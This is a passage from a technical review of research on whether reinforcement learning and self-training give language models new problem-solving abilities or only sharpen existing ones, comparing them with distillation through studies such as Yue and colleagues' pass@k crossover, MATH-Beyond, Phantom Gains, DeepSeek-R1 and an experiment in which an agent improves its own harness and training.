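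The arithmetic assumes that the model will put the steps together. If c is the chance that it tries the right five steps in the right order, its success rate is c × p⁵, so improving p helps little when c is close to zero. In experiments, models often fail to put the steps together. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models with reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill alone, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that combined two of them.

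*Select and Improve* (2026) tested the same thing with chains of algebra problems, in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts brought large gains if the model's earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without those examples it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual parts. The paper notes that an earlier study, by contrast, found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has, so the need for prior examples may depend on the task.

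Once a model can combine two skills, it seems able to combine more. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems into two-part problems and trained models on them. A 4-billion-parameter model then solved 69.4% of three-part problems, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on the original problems alone. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 80.4% and 70.1%.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examines the structure of solutions to a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Each solution forms a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models solved problems with more numbers and new tree shapes than they had seen in training. They mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on some lopsided shapes throughout. A pass@k score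 would show that a model had improved but not that it was reusing old calculations in new arrangements.

### Two sceptical positions

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, holds that training a language model on its own outputs only makes outputs it could already produce more likely. Taken literally, this is true of all training, including distillation, because a language model gives every possible output some probability. But he also says that the gains from training on a model's own outputs are limited. In his experience, they had run out after two or three rounds. He argues that once a model has learned to produce only its better outputs, it can no longer distinguish the best of them. In games, search keeps finding new positions to learn from, and he thinks language models lack an equivalent.

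Song and colleagues measured a shrinking generation–verification gap, which supports Branwen's view where the model judges its own answers. An outside verifier doesn't lose its ability to tell answers apart in this way, and Branwen is more favourable towards loops with checkable answers. Willison (2025) quotes a later comment in which Branwen describes OpenAI's o1 as mainly a source of training data for its successors. When o1 eventually reaches the right answer, a developer can remove the dead ends and train the next model on the clean version. Branwen added that, without evidence of transfer to distant tasks, this might still be a one-time improvement on benchmarks.

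Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a different objection to copying. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he imagines a model that learns by watching another network improve at the video game Breakout, starting from random play, over a million rounds of training. The imitator's parameters are then frozen. To keep improving as the original would, it would have to reproduce, in its temporary internal activity, everything the original does by changing its parameters, which Byrnes considers impossible in practice. On this view, a distilled student receives what its teacher can do at one moment but not the process that made the teacher better. None of the four definitions captures that loss, because each compares two fixed models.

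Critics in the discussion of the post replied that a language model can write notes and read them later, so it can build on its own discoveries without changing its parameters. Byrnes answered by imagining a model whose training text contained no linear algebra or anything derived from it, and whose prompt contains several textbooks on the subject. He predicted that it would fail on hard questions that the books don't answer directly, because with fixed parameters it has to make sense of the unfamiliar text from scratch each time it writes a token. One critic thought a model could learn to write explanations suited to its own way of reading. Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes wrote, so both sides were relying on intuition.

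Self-training does change the parameters, so this argument doesn't directly apply to it. Byrnes still believes that a closed system of language models cannot invent useful new concepts and train them into itself. When a critic pointed to a system that was making progress in mathematics, Byrnes replied that it relied on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without one. But Lean can only accept or reject a proof, so the model would have to propose any useful new concept before Lean could check a proof that used it.

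## Whether self-training reaches problems the base model cannot solve

Most experiments on this question give a base model and its trained version the same large number of attempts at each problem, to see whether the trained version solves problems the base model cannot. The results conflict, partly because the experiments used different training methods, base models and problems, and some problems left more room for improvement than others.

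### The crossover in pass@k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence that reinforcement learning only sharpens what the starting model can already do, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared RLVR models, most of them released by other groups, with their starting models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Both models in each pair received the same prompt, usually with 128 to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RLVR models did better on a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts.

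Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it at several stages. The table gives the percentage of competition problems it solved, both for the problems used in training and for 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
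| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 steps. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at larger k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises one rate to 90% and lowers the other to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 0.10 to 0.45, but the base model has the higher average pass@k from seven attempts onwards. At 64 attempts, the base model scores 0.999 and the trained model scores 0.50.

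The results on individual problems fit this pattern. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 at least once. After RLVR it solved 19, all among the original 23. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, another model no longer solved four after RLVR and solved one that it hadn't solved before.

A model can also reach the right number through bad reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses therefore explain little of the base model's coverage, at least on that benchmark.

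Yue and colleagues also tested a distilled model, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning from its much larger model, R1. The distilled model solved more problems than its base model however many attempts they were given, while an RLVR model with the same base lost its early lead over the base as attempts increased. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can bring in new reasoning patterns and that current RLVR does not. However, they tested only one distilled model to support the claim about distillation, and they did not match training data or computation in the comparison.

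A single attempt can understate what a base model can solve. In a smaller experiment, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model, always choosing its most likely next token, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. With random sampling, the base model already solved these problems 23.5% of the time on average, and it solved each of them at least once within 64 attempts.

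### The same crossover without a teacher

In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) found a similar crossover with a different training method. Each task gives two examples of a text transformation, such as reformatting a name or a date. The model has to write a short program that also works on hidden examples. An exact interpreter checks the programs, and no larger model takes part.

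Strozzi first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on short programs and treated the result as the base model. Strozzi then ran two rounds of self-training, using only the model's own programs that passed the check. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in one run. The harder tasks include programs with one more operation than any in the training data.

| Model | Easier tasks, 8 attempts | Easier tasks, 64 attempts | Harder tasks, 8 attempts | Harder tasks, 64 attempts |
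|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 46.0 | 68.0 | 38.0 | 57.5 |
| After two rounds | 53.0 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 52.5 |

In all four of Strozzi's training runs, the base model outperformed the trained model at 64 attempts on both sets of tasks. On the easier tasks, the gain at eight attempts, averaged over the four runs, fell from 7.2 points in the first round to 1.9 in the second.

The number of different correct programs per solved task in the training data rose from 2.79 to 4.05, but the trained model still gained much less from extra attempts than the base model did. Counting the different solutions in a training set is therefore a poor way to check whether a model is losing coverage.

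The experiment allowed only sixty-four attempts and ran for only two rounds, which limits what it can show about the problems a model can solve. Strozzi also suggests that the result may depend on the checker, which rewards only correct programs the model already finds and does not reward exploration. The experiment is good evidence that filtering and fine-tuning can narrow coverage even when the checker makes no mistakes. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, which also uses failed attempts.

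### ProRL and longer training

ProRL, a long reinforcement learning run that Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA described in 2025, is the main counterexample. According to Strozzi, it raised pass@k at every number of attempts and solved some problems on which the base model had always failed. In graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours, the trained model also handled larger graphs than it had practised on.

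A separate NVIDIA report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), describes how the company trained the model it released from this work. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours and drew on some 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Much of the method was meant to prevent "entropy collapse", in which a model becomes so sure of a few outputs that it stops trying others:

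- The model sampled at a temperature of 1.2.
- The update rule let unlikely tokens gain probability faster than the standard rule allows.
- Training skipped problems on which every attempt in a group succeeded or every attempt failed.
- The KL penalty was small, and the researchers periodically replaced the reference copy from which it measures drift with a recent version of the model, so that the penalty would not hold training back.

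The single-attempt score rose by 14.7% on mathematics and by 54.8% on logic puzzles. The starting model was already strong in mathematics, so it may have had more to learn from the puzzles. Some of the gain on puzzles could also come from learning the answer format the checker expects.

ProRL's "base model" was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small student that had already learned to reason from R1's text, so the run can't establish what self-training achieves without a teacher. It is still evidence that reinforcement learning can get a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, provided that its earlier failures reflected a real inability. Strozzi warns that they may not have. In the text-transformation tasks, some types of problem had a success rate of zero when only three to five examples were tested, but the same model solved 5% to 38% of them in a larger sample.

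### Problems that base models fail

Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built *MATH-Beyond*, a benchmark to test such claims. Base models solve nearly every problem in common mathematics benchmarks within 1,024 attempts, so too few unsolved problems remain to measure whether training expands what a model can solve. The researchers began with 53,682 competition problems and removed any with ambiguous answers. They kept a sample of those that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model failed to solve in 16 attempts, and confirmed the listed answers with stronger models. Finally, they gave a range of models with up to 8 billion parameters 1,024 attempts at each remaining problem. This left 181 problems that at least one model never solved.

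Each trained model then attempts the problems its base model failed. The expansion rate is the share it solves within 1,024 attempts, though the base model may have missed a few of these by bad luck.

| Trained model | Method | Problems its base model failed | Expansion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 5.2% |
| NVIDIA's ProRL model, version 1 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 7.8% |
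| NVIDIA's ProRL model, version 2 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9.6% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 66.4% |

The longer-trained version of NVIDIA's model solved 11 problems, only two more than the earlier version. Skywork-OR1 did better, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that its developers used a higher temperature and adjusted training to keep its outputs varied. But it also started from a larger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exploration.

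The distilled models have a large lead, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues caution that the two groups had different starting points. The Qwen3 students started from plain pretrained models, while the reinforcement learning runs started from models that had already learned from R1, so those runs could improve only by adding something that distillation had not already supplied.

These results are less favourable to ProRL than its own tests, but they don't contradict it, because the benchmark includes no puzzles such as graph colouring. It covers only school-level competition mathematics, in which NVIDIA's starting model was already well trained.

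### A curriculum that includes a teacher

A study from June 2026 reports much larger gains. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds, each with three steps:

1. The model attempts every training problem 256 times, which sorts the problems by how many attempts it needs.
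2. A teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the model rarely or never solved, and the model is fine-tuned on them.
3. GRPO then trains the model on a range of problems near the limit of its ability.

Across three mathematics benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the new models solved 226 of the 538 problems that their base models had failed to solve in 256 attempts. They failed 38 that their base models had solved, for a net gain of 188.

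The second step is distillation. Over three rounds, each model received teacher-written solutions to 60 to 103 problems, chosen because they were hard for that model. Cai and colleagues did not test the curriculum without these solutions, or the solutions without reinforcement learning, so the source of the gain is unknown. Although the method may use very little teacher text, its results aren't evidence that self-training alone expands what a model can solve.

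Some of the baseline scores also look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a specialised reasoning model, solved 16.7% of AIME 2024 within 256 attempts, compared with 40.0% for the older, general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. The test may have cut off long answers or failed to parse them. If so, part of that model's improvement may have come from learning to finish before the cutoff.

### Combining known skills

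These questions are hard to settle with large pretrained models because nobody can check all their pretraining data. Experiments with invented tasks avoid this problem.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught 25 functions that change a string of text to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The functions had meaningless names, such as "func_16", so the model could not guess what they did. It first learned each function separately. It then trained on problems that apply one function to the result of another. In this second stage, the definitions were hidden and the model received a reward only for the correct final string. The test problems used functions absent from the second stage.

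| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct two-function answers | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| GRPO on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

Training on pairs also raised accuracy on four-function problems from 1% to about 15%. Practising single functions did not have this effect, which may explain why *OMEGA* found little transfer from separate mathematical skills to combined ones. Some of the ability carried over to a different task. After learning to combine string functions, a model reached 35% accuracy on number puzzles that required three steps, as long as it already knew the individual steps.

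Yuan and colleagues report that pass@k also rose substantially on problems where it had been near zero. This is better evidence than accuracy alone that self-training expanded the range of problems the model can solve.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, went further by controlling all of the pretraining. They trained a small model from scratch on an invented system of rewriting rules. One rule replaces "ae" with "c", and another replaces "bc" with "a". The model had to reduce a long string to a single target symbol, and its reward depended only on the last symbol and the format. The output limit of 256 tokens was too short to solve the harder problems one step at a time.

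On 80 such problems, the pretrained model solved 17.5% within 1,024 attempts and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve hard problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps, for instance by replacing "bae" with "a" directly, although its pretraining data contained no merged steps of this kind. The merged steps began to spread after about 5,000 rounds and outnumbered single steps by about round 12,500, so a shorter run would have ended before most of the change.

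This is the clearest evidence of expansion in a language model without a teacher, although the result depends partly on the output limit. With a higher limit, the pretrained model might have solved some of the same problems one step at a time. The new ability is a shorter way to derive answers that already followed from the old rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar result with Qwen3-4B, which learned to simplify logic circuits in ways it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts.

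In both studies, fine-tuning on successful attempts did worse than GRPO. Abdulsalam and colleagues traced the difference to invalid steps. An attempt can contain an invalid step and still end in the right symbol, and fine-tuning then copies the whole attempt. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem. If n of G attempts succeed, and a step appears in k₊ successes and k₋ failures, the reward pushes its probability in proportion to

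k₊ / n − k₋ / (G − n)

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and a bad step appears in 2 successes and 9 failures. The step's share of successes minus its share of failures is 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25, so GRPO makes the step less likely. Fine-tuning ignores the nine failures and makes it more likely. The experiments in *DeepSeekMath* left this comparison unresolved, which is a reason not to extend Strozzi's result to reinforcement learning in general.

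Models did not learn every useful strategy through reinforcement learning. In a further experiment, *Select and Improve* fine-tuned models to solve chains of algebra problems by working only forwards, only backwards, or in either direction. Reinforcement learning helped the one-direction models solve longer chains, but only on problems suited to the direction they knew. The model trained in both directions improved on both types of problem because it learned when to use each direction.

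### What could reconcile the results

The choice of problems explains some of the disagreement. Qwen2.5-7B solves 96.2% of a standard set of MATH problems within 256 attempts, so training can raise that figure by at most 3.8 points but can lower it by far more. Yuan and colleagues describe a "reranking illusion", in which an average over easy and hard problems hides a new skill that matters only on the hard ones. They also argue that training gives a model little incentive to learn a new skill when its old ones already earn the reward. But this can't be the full explanation, because coverage still fell in the GRPO run by Yue and colleagues, where the base model couldn't solve about 31% of the new problems in 256 attempts.

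The length of training matters because a problem with no successful attempts gives no reward signal. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, Cai and colleagues calculate that the chance of a group of G attempts containing both a success and a failure is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

With p at one in a thousand and 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 1.6%, so a short run would probably learn nothing from such a problem. A run that returned to it 100 times would make 1,600 attempts and have about an 80% chance of at least one success, even if the model had not improved. After one success, GRPO makes that solution more likely, so the next success comes sooner. A long run can therefore reach problems that a test with 1,024 attempts records as unsolved, because training draws more samples than the test.

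A longer run makes no practical difference for an answer as rare as E in the five-answer example unless practice on related problems first raises p, as it did for the three-function problems.

Longer training does not help if the model stops producing varied attempts. In the run by Yue and colleagues, longer training steadily reduced coverage, whereas NVIDIA's researchers took several measures to keep attempts varied. Yue and colleagues tested whether loss of variety was the whole cause by raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's. Coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. A higher temperature adds randomness at every token but cannot restore a particular line of reasoning that training has made very unlikely. Increasing the number of attempts per training problem from 8 to 32 also helped somewhat, but the base model still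 overtook the trained one.

The two groups disagree about the KL penalty. Yue and colleagues found that adding one left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. *Scaling Up RL* found that a penalty ten times smaller helped keep outputs varied. Its explanation is that a plain pretrained model must move far from its starting point to learn step-by-step reasoning, while a distilled model already reasons coherently and benefits from staying close. NVIDIA also replaced the reference copy periodically, so its model was not tied to its original distribution for the whole run.

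The experiments suggest that ordinary RLVR on a pretrained model mostly sharpens existing abilities but can add new ones under narrower conditions. The model must already be able to produce the parts of a solution, some training problems must reward combining those parts while remaining within the model's reach, and training must continue long enough without narrowing the model's output to a few familiar answers. The invented tasks were designed to meet these conditions, but it is less clear how often ordinary mathematics and programming problems meet them.

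### Solutions that no teacher had

If nobody has solved a problem before, a model cannot copy a known answer to it. But a new solution may come from the search around the model, from what the model learned in training, or from both.

DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) used search alone. A language model wrote short programs, an evaluator scored them, and the best ones went back into the prompt as examples for further attempts. In eight dimensions, the system found a larger cap set (a collection of points with no three in a line) than any previously known. Because the model's parameters never changed, the model without the search and its collected examples would have been no more likely to find the construction afterwards than before.

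AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, also trains its network, applying AlphaZero's loop of search and training to proofs in Lean. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, taking up to three days per problem. On hard problems it also generated many variations and trained on those before solving the original. The network had already learned from human mathematics, but it found these proofs without copying a teacher's solutions.

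The number of solved Olympiad problems combines the effects of what the network knew at the start, what it learned from the variations and what the search added. Researchers could separate these effects by testing the network without search before and after training, as Silver and colleagues did for AlphaGo Zero.

The same applies to the open problems that AI systems proved in 2026. A correct new proof shows that the whole system could reach it, but one success is little evidence of how likely the model was to produce it. If a system needed a million independent attempts, a reasonable estimate of its chance per attempt is one in a million, and the model might have had the same chance before any self-training. Earlier distillation could also have supplied the techniques, even though no teacher had the proof itself.

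A developer can turn such a discovery into an ability of the model by training it on the proof. To check whether this worked, the developer would need to test the model without search on related problems it has not seen, since it could reproduce the original proof from memory.

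## Distillation and self-training compared on the same problems

In earlier comparisons of distillation with self-training, Yue and colleagues tested only one distilled model, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested models with different starting points. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead trained copies of one model, Qwen3-8B, on the same stream of mathematics problems and varied where the training answers came from.

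Each run had three rounds of 256 problems, and each round ended with fine-tuning on at most one answer per problem. Xu and colleagues chose the answers in three ways:

- **Majority vote:** the model answered each problem eight times, and they kept an answer that agreed with the most common result.
- **Answer key:** the model answered four times, and they kept a correct answer.
- **Teacher:** a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, answered four times, and they kept a correct answer.

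The majority vote and the teacher each supplied about 250 examples per round, and the answer key supplied 205 to 220. Another run used the majority vote as a reward in reinforcement learning.

Each test consisted of 128 attempts at each of 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026. Xu and colleagues pooled eleven tests of the untrained model, for a total of 1,408 attempts per problem. The model got about 18% of them right. It never solved ten of the problems and solved another twelve between one and five times.

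For each problem, they then calculated how likely the result after training would be if the success rate had not changed. Suppose a problem had no correct answers in the 1,408 attempts before training and one in the 128 after it. Those 128 are a twelfth of all the attempts, so a single correct answer would fall among them by chance one time in twelve, which is too often to count as evidence. Two correct answers would both fall among them only 0.7% of the time. The full method also adjusts for testing 60 problems at once. As a check, they treated each of the eleven tests of the untrained model in turn as if it had come after training, and the method found no improvements.

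The last three columns of the table count the problems on which each trained model improved.

| Source of training answers | Change in accuracy (points) | Never solved before (10) | Solved 1–5 times (12) | Solved more often (38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, run 1 | +3.3 | 0 | 2 | 17 |
| Majority vote, run 2 | −1.5 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Majority vote, run 3 | +0.7 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Answer key | +1.8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
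| Teacher, run 1 | +13.0 | 3 | 7 | 26 |
| Teacher, run 2 | +14.7 | 4 | 7 | 26 |
| Teacher, run 3 | +15.8 | 2 | 6 | 25 |
| Majority vote, reinforcement learning | +1.6 | 0 | 1 | 11 |

On the 22 problems that the untrained model rarely or never solved, the teacher's students improved on 8 to 11 and the self-trained models on at most 2. In a statistical model of the results, the teacher's answers raised the odds of success almost seven times as much on these 22 problems as on the others, so the teacher's larger overall gain does not fully explain the difference. Majority voting raised the odds by roughly the same factor on both groups.

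The evidence is much weaker for the ten problems that the untrained model never solved. Over all the runs, the teacher's students improved on five of them and the self-trained models on two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whether the teacher caused expansion on the other twelve depends on how many attempts the untrained model gets. Even a problem it solved five times in 1,408 attempts has an estimated success rate of only 0.36%, so 128 attempts would all fail about 63% of the time.

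### An untrained model that seemed to expand

Xu and colleagues applied the expansion rule from *MATH-Beyond* to two tests of the same untrained model. The model failed 25 problems in the first test and solved seven of them in the second, which gives an expansion rate of 28% without any training. It solved each of the seven only once in 128 attempts.

This happens because the rule applies only to problems the model failed the first time, and some of those failures were bad luck. A problem with a success rate of 0.5% has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts. If it goes unsolved, it has a 47% chance of being solved in the next 128 attempts and being counted as a new ability.

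The untrained model's expansion rate averaged 17.6% over all 110 ordered pairs of tests and ranged from 0% to 36.4%. The models fine-tuned on their own answers scored between 16.7% and 36.4%, so the measure can't distinguish them from the untrained model. The distilled models scored 54.5% to 66.7%, well above that range. Requiring two correct answers eliminated all seven false gains in the first comparison, but the untrained model's average over the 110 pairs was still 5.8%. That average came close to zero only when at least five correct answers were required.

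According to Xu and colleagues, nobody had previously measured what result the rule produces when nothing has changed. Their 28% doesn't transfer directly to *MATH-Beyond*, which uses different problems and 1,024 attempts, but a problem with a success rate of one in a thousand would still go unsolved in all 1,024 attempts 36% of the time. DeepScaleR and NVIDIA's two ProRL models gained only 6 to 11 problems each on that benchmark, and luck could explain some or all of those gains. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for the distilled models' far higher rates.

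Counting losses as well as gains avoids this bias, because an untrained model would on average lose as many problems as it gained. Cai and colleagues' trained models gained about six times as many problems as they lost, which is too lopsided to be luck. Comparisons of average pass@k, including the one in which Yue and colleagues found a crossover, also avoid the bias because they don't select problems that the base model failed.

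Testing each problem once at temperature zero is no safer, although in principle it should always give the same answer. On 200 MATH problems, the untrained model appeared to learn six and forget nine between two such tests, mainly because the server processed many requests together. In a separate trial, sending requests one at a time cut changed results from 16 to 4.

### Losses and limits

Self-training also made the model worse at some problems it had usually solved before. Xu and colleagues assembled 1,163 problems of middling difficulty for this model, where a change in either direction would be easy to see. Training on answers checked against the key raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, moving 149 problems from mostly unsolved to mostly solved and 106 the other way. Training on answers chosen by majority vote gained 145 problems and lost 88. An untrained model tested equally often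 typically gained ten and lost eight, so chance alone does not explain the losses. However, because the problems were chosen to reveal such changes, these figures overstate how much a model would forget on an ordinary mix of problems.

The distilled model appeared to lose even more problems, 177, but it had learned to write long answers like its teacher's and often reached the length limit before giving a final answer. Among the answers it finished, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%, though part of that rise may be because it tended to finish the easier problems. The limit was four times higher on AIME, and 36% to 46% of the distilled models' answers still exceeded it, so the table probably understates the teacher's advantage.

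Xu and colleagues limit their conclusion to the training they tested, three rounds (about 270 updates) on one model family. They also trained only an adapter, which is a small set of parameters added to the model, and left the original ones fixed. Both NVIDIA's ProRL run and the experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues were far longer.

The comparison provides the least evidence about reinforcement learning. On the AIME training stream, the model collapsed into endless repetition with all three random seeds, and 76% of the answers used for its row in the table hit the length limit. Its reward was a majority vote, which was wrong about half the time by the last round. No run combined reinforcement learning with a reliable verifier, the method that has produced the best evidence of expansion. The answer-key version of fine-tuning ran only once on the AIME stream.

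### How DeepSeek made R1

The best-known comparison at a larger scale comes from DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the company trained its reasoning model R1 and then used R1's training data to teach smaller models. The recipe has five stages, and the percentages are scores on AIME 2024:

1. Reinforcement learning with GRPO turned DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, into R1-Zero. The rewards came from automatic checks of the answer and its format. The score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.
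2. DeepSeek collected thousands of correct R1-Zero answers, and people and another DeepSeek model rewrote them in a more natural style. Fine-tuning V3-Base on the results gave a more readable model that scored 59.0%.
3. A second run of reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language, raised the score to 74.0%.
4. The model from stage 3 answered a large set of problems, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct answers. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks. Fine-tuning V3-Base on all 800,000 gave 78.1%.
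5. A final run of reinforcement learning, which also used trained scoring models for helpfulness and safety, produced R1, at 79.8%.

The recipe alternates between search and imitation. In stages 2 and 4, a fresh copy of V3-Base learned from text written by stronger models, which had themselves been trained from V3-Base through earlier search.

Even R1-Zero may have learned partly from other models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that V3-Base's pretraining text included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI models, though they say they did not add such text deliberately. To test whether reinforcement learning works without exposure to another model's long reasoning, they applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version.

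### Reinforcement learning against distillation at 32 billion parameters

Guo and colleagues then trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B. They trained one with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, so the model made more than five million attempts. They only fine-tuned the other copy, using the 800,000 examples from stage 4. This distilled copy scored higher on every benchmark, including 62.1% against 55.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 57.2% against 40.2% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench.

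A student may need far less text than that. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) had R1 answer each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 once. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on all the answers, including the roughly 15% that were wrong. They then compared the resulting model with three that other groups had trained from the same base using only reinforcement learning. The table combines their scores with DeepSeek's.

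| Model trained from Qwen2.5-32B | Method | Training data | AIME 2024, pass@1 | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 800,000 examples | 72.6 | Guo and colleagues |
| Student of R1 | Distillation | 920 answers | 61.2 | Hu and colleagues |
| DAPO-32B | Reinforcement learning | 17,000 problems | 50.6 | Hu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | Reinforcement learning | over 5 million attempts | 47.0 | Guo and colleagues |
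| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 57,000 problems | 41.9 | Hu and colleagues |
| SimpleRL-32B | Reinforcement learning | 8,000 problems | 27.3 | Hu and colleagues |
| None (base model) | – | – | 16.8 | Hu and colleagues |

The two groups used different sampling temperatures, so small differences between their figures mean little. The distilled student also led on pass@8, with 82.7% against 71.3% for DAPO-32B, but eight attempts are too few to test for expansion.

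Hu and colleagues attribute distillation's advantage to more flexible reasoning. The models trained with reinforcement learning tended to choose a method at the start and follow it step by step, much as the base model did. The model distilled from R1 often expressed doubt about its work, went back and tried a different approach. On this account, reinforcement learning had little of this behavior to reinforce, because the base model rarely wrote words such as "wait" or "alternatively". Distillation made these words common with a few hundred examples.

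To test the explanation, Hu and colleagues blocked the student from producing the words most typical of this style. Its score on AIME 2024 fell from 61.2% to 50.3%, about the same as DAPO-32B's. The student sometimes got around the ban by expressing the same doubts in Chinese, which suggests that it had learned more than a set of English phrases. But banning common words such as "but" and "me" could damage any model's writing, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of changing approach. The student's answers were also nearly twice as long as DAPO-32B's, which left more room for second thoughts.

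The size and pretraining of the base model seem to matter a great deal for this explanation. V3-Base did learn to reflect through reinforcement learning, but Guo and colleagues report that their early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve results on AIME. They later succeeded with Qwen2-Math-7B, so size isn't a strict barrier.

### A stronger model as the improver

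A stronger model can also help by deciding how to change a weaker one. *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent built from Qwen3.8-27B and a simple harness, the program that manages the model's prompts and tools. An "improver" could rewrite the harness, train the model or do both, in ten rounds of up to three hours each. The improver was either the agent itself, with each new version taking over the next round, or one of two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. It received only a broad goal, with no benchmark name or scores.

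The table shows percentage scores on the benchmarks that matched each goal. Terminal-Bench consists of practical command-line tasks, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

| Goal | Benchmark | Before | Improved by itself | By GPT-5.6 Sol | By GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GPQA Diamond | 65.2 | 69.2 | 58.6 | 68.7 |
| Reasoning | AIME 2026 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
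| Use of tools | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 7.9 | 9.0 |
| Knowledge | SimpleQA | 82.0 | 88.0 | 86.6 | 82.0 |

The stronger models were not consistently better improvers, but they won some comparisons when Qu and colleagues named the benchmark and allowed feedback from it. In that setting, GPT-5.6 Sol raised the AIME 2026 score to 70.0%, compared with 60.0% for the agent improving itself, and both outside models did better on SimpleQA.

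Effort may explain part of the result. In the runs without benchmark feedback, the agent spent 25 to 29 hours improving itself, while GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after little more than one hour and GPT-6 Astra after four to seven. Neither outside model changed the agent's parameters in any of those runs, so no distillation took place, and the experiment compares skill and persistence in directing research. The agent did train itself in two runs. In the knowledge run, a new harness raised its SimpleQA score from 82.0% to 85.0%, and fine-tuning on 48 examples the agent had made raised it to 88.0%. The same run lowered its GPQA Diamond score by 12.2 points.

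The differences are also small. On Terminal-Bench, the agent solved two more of the 89 tasks after improving itself, and Qu and colleagues report one run for each combination of goal and improver. Xu and colleagues' untrained control is a good reason not to read much into differences of that size.

### Inherited search

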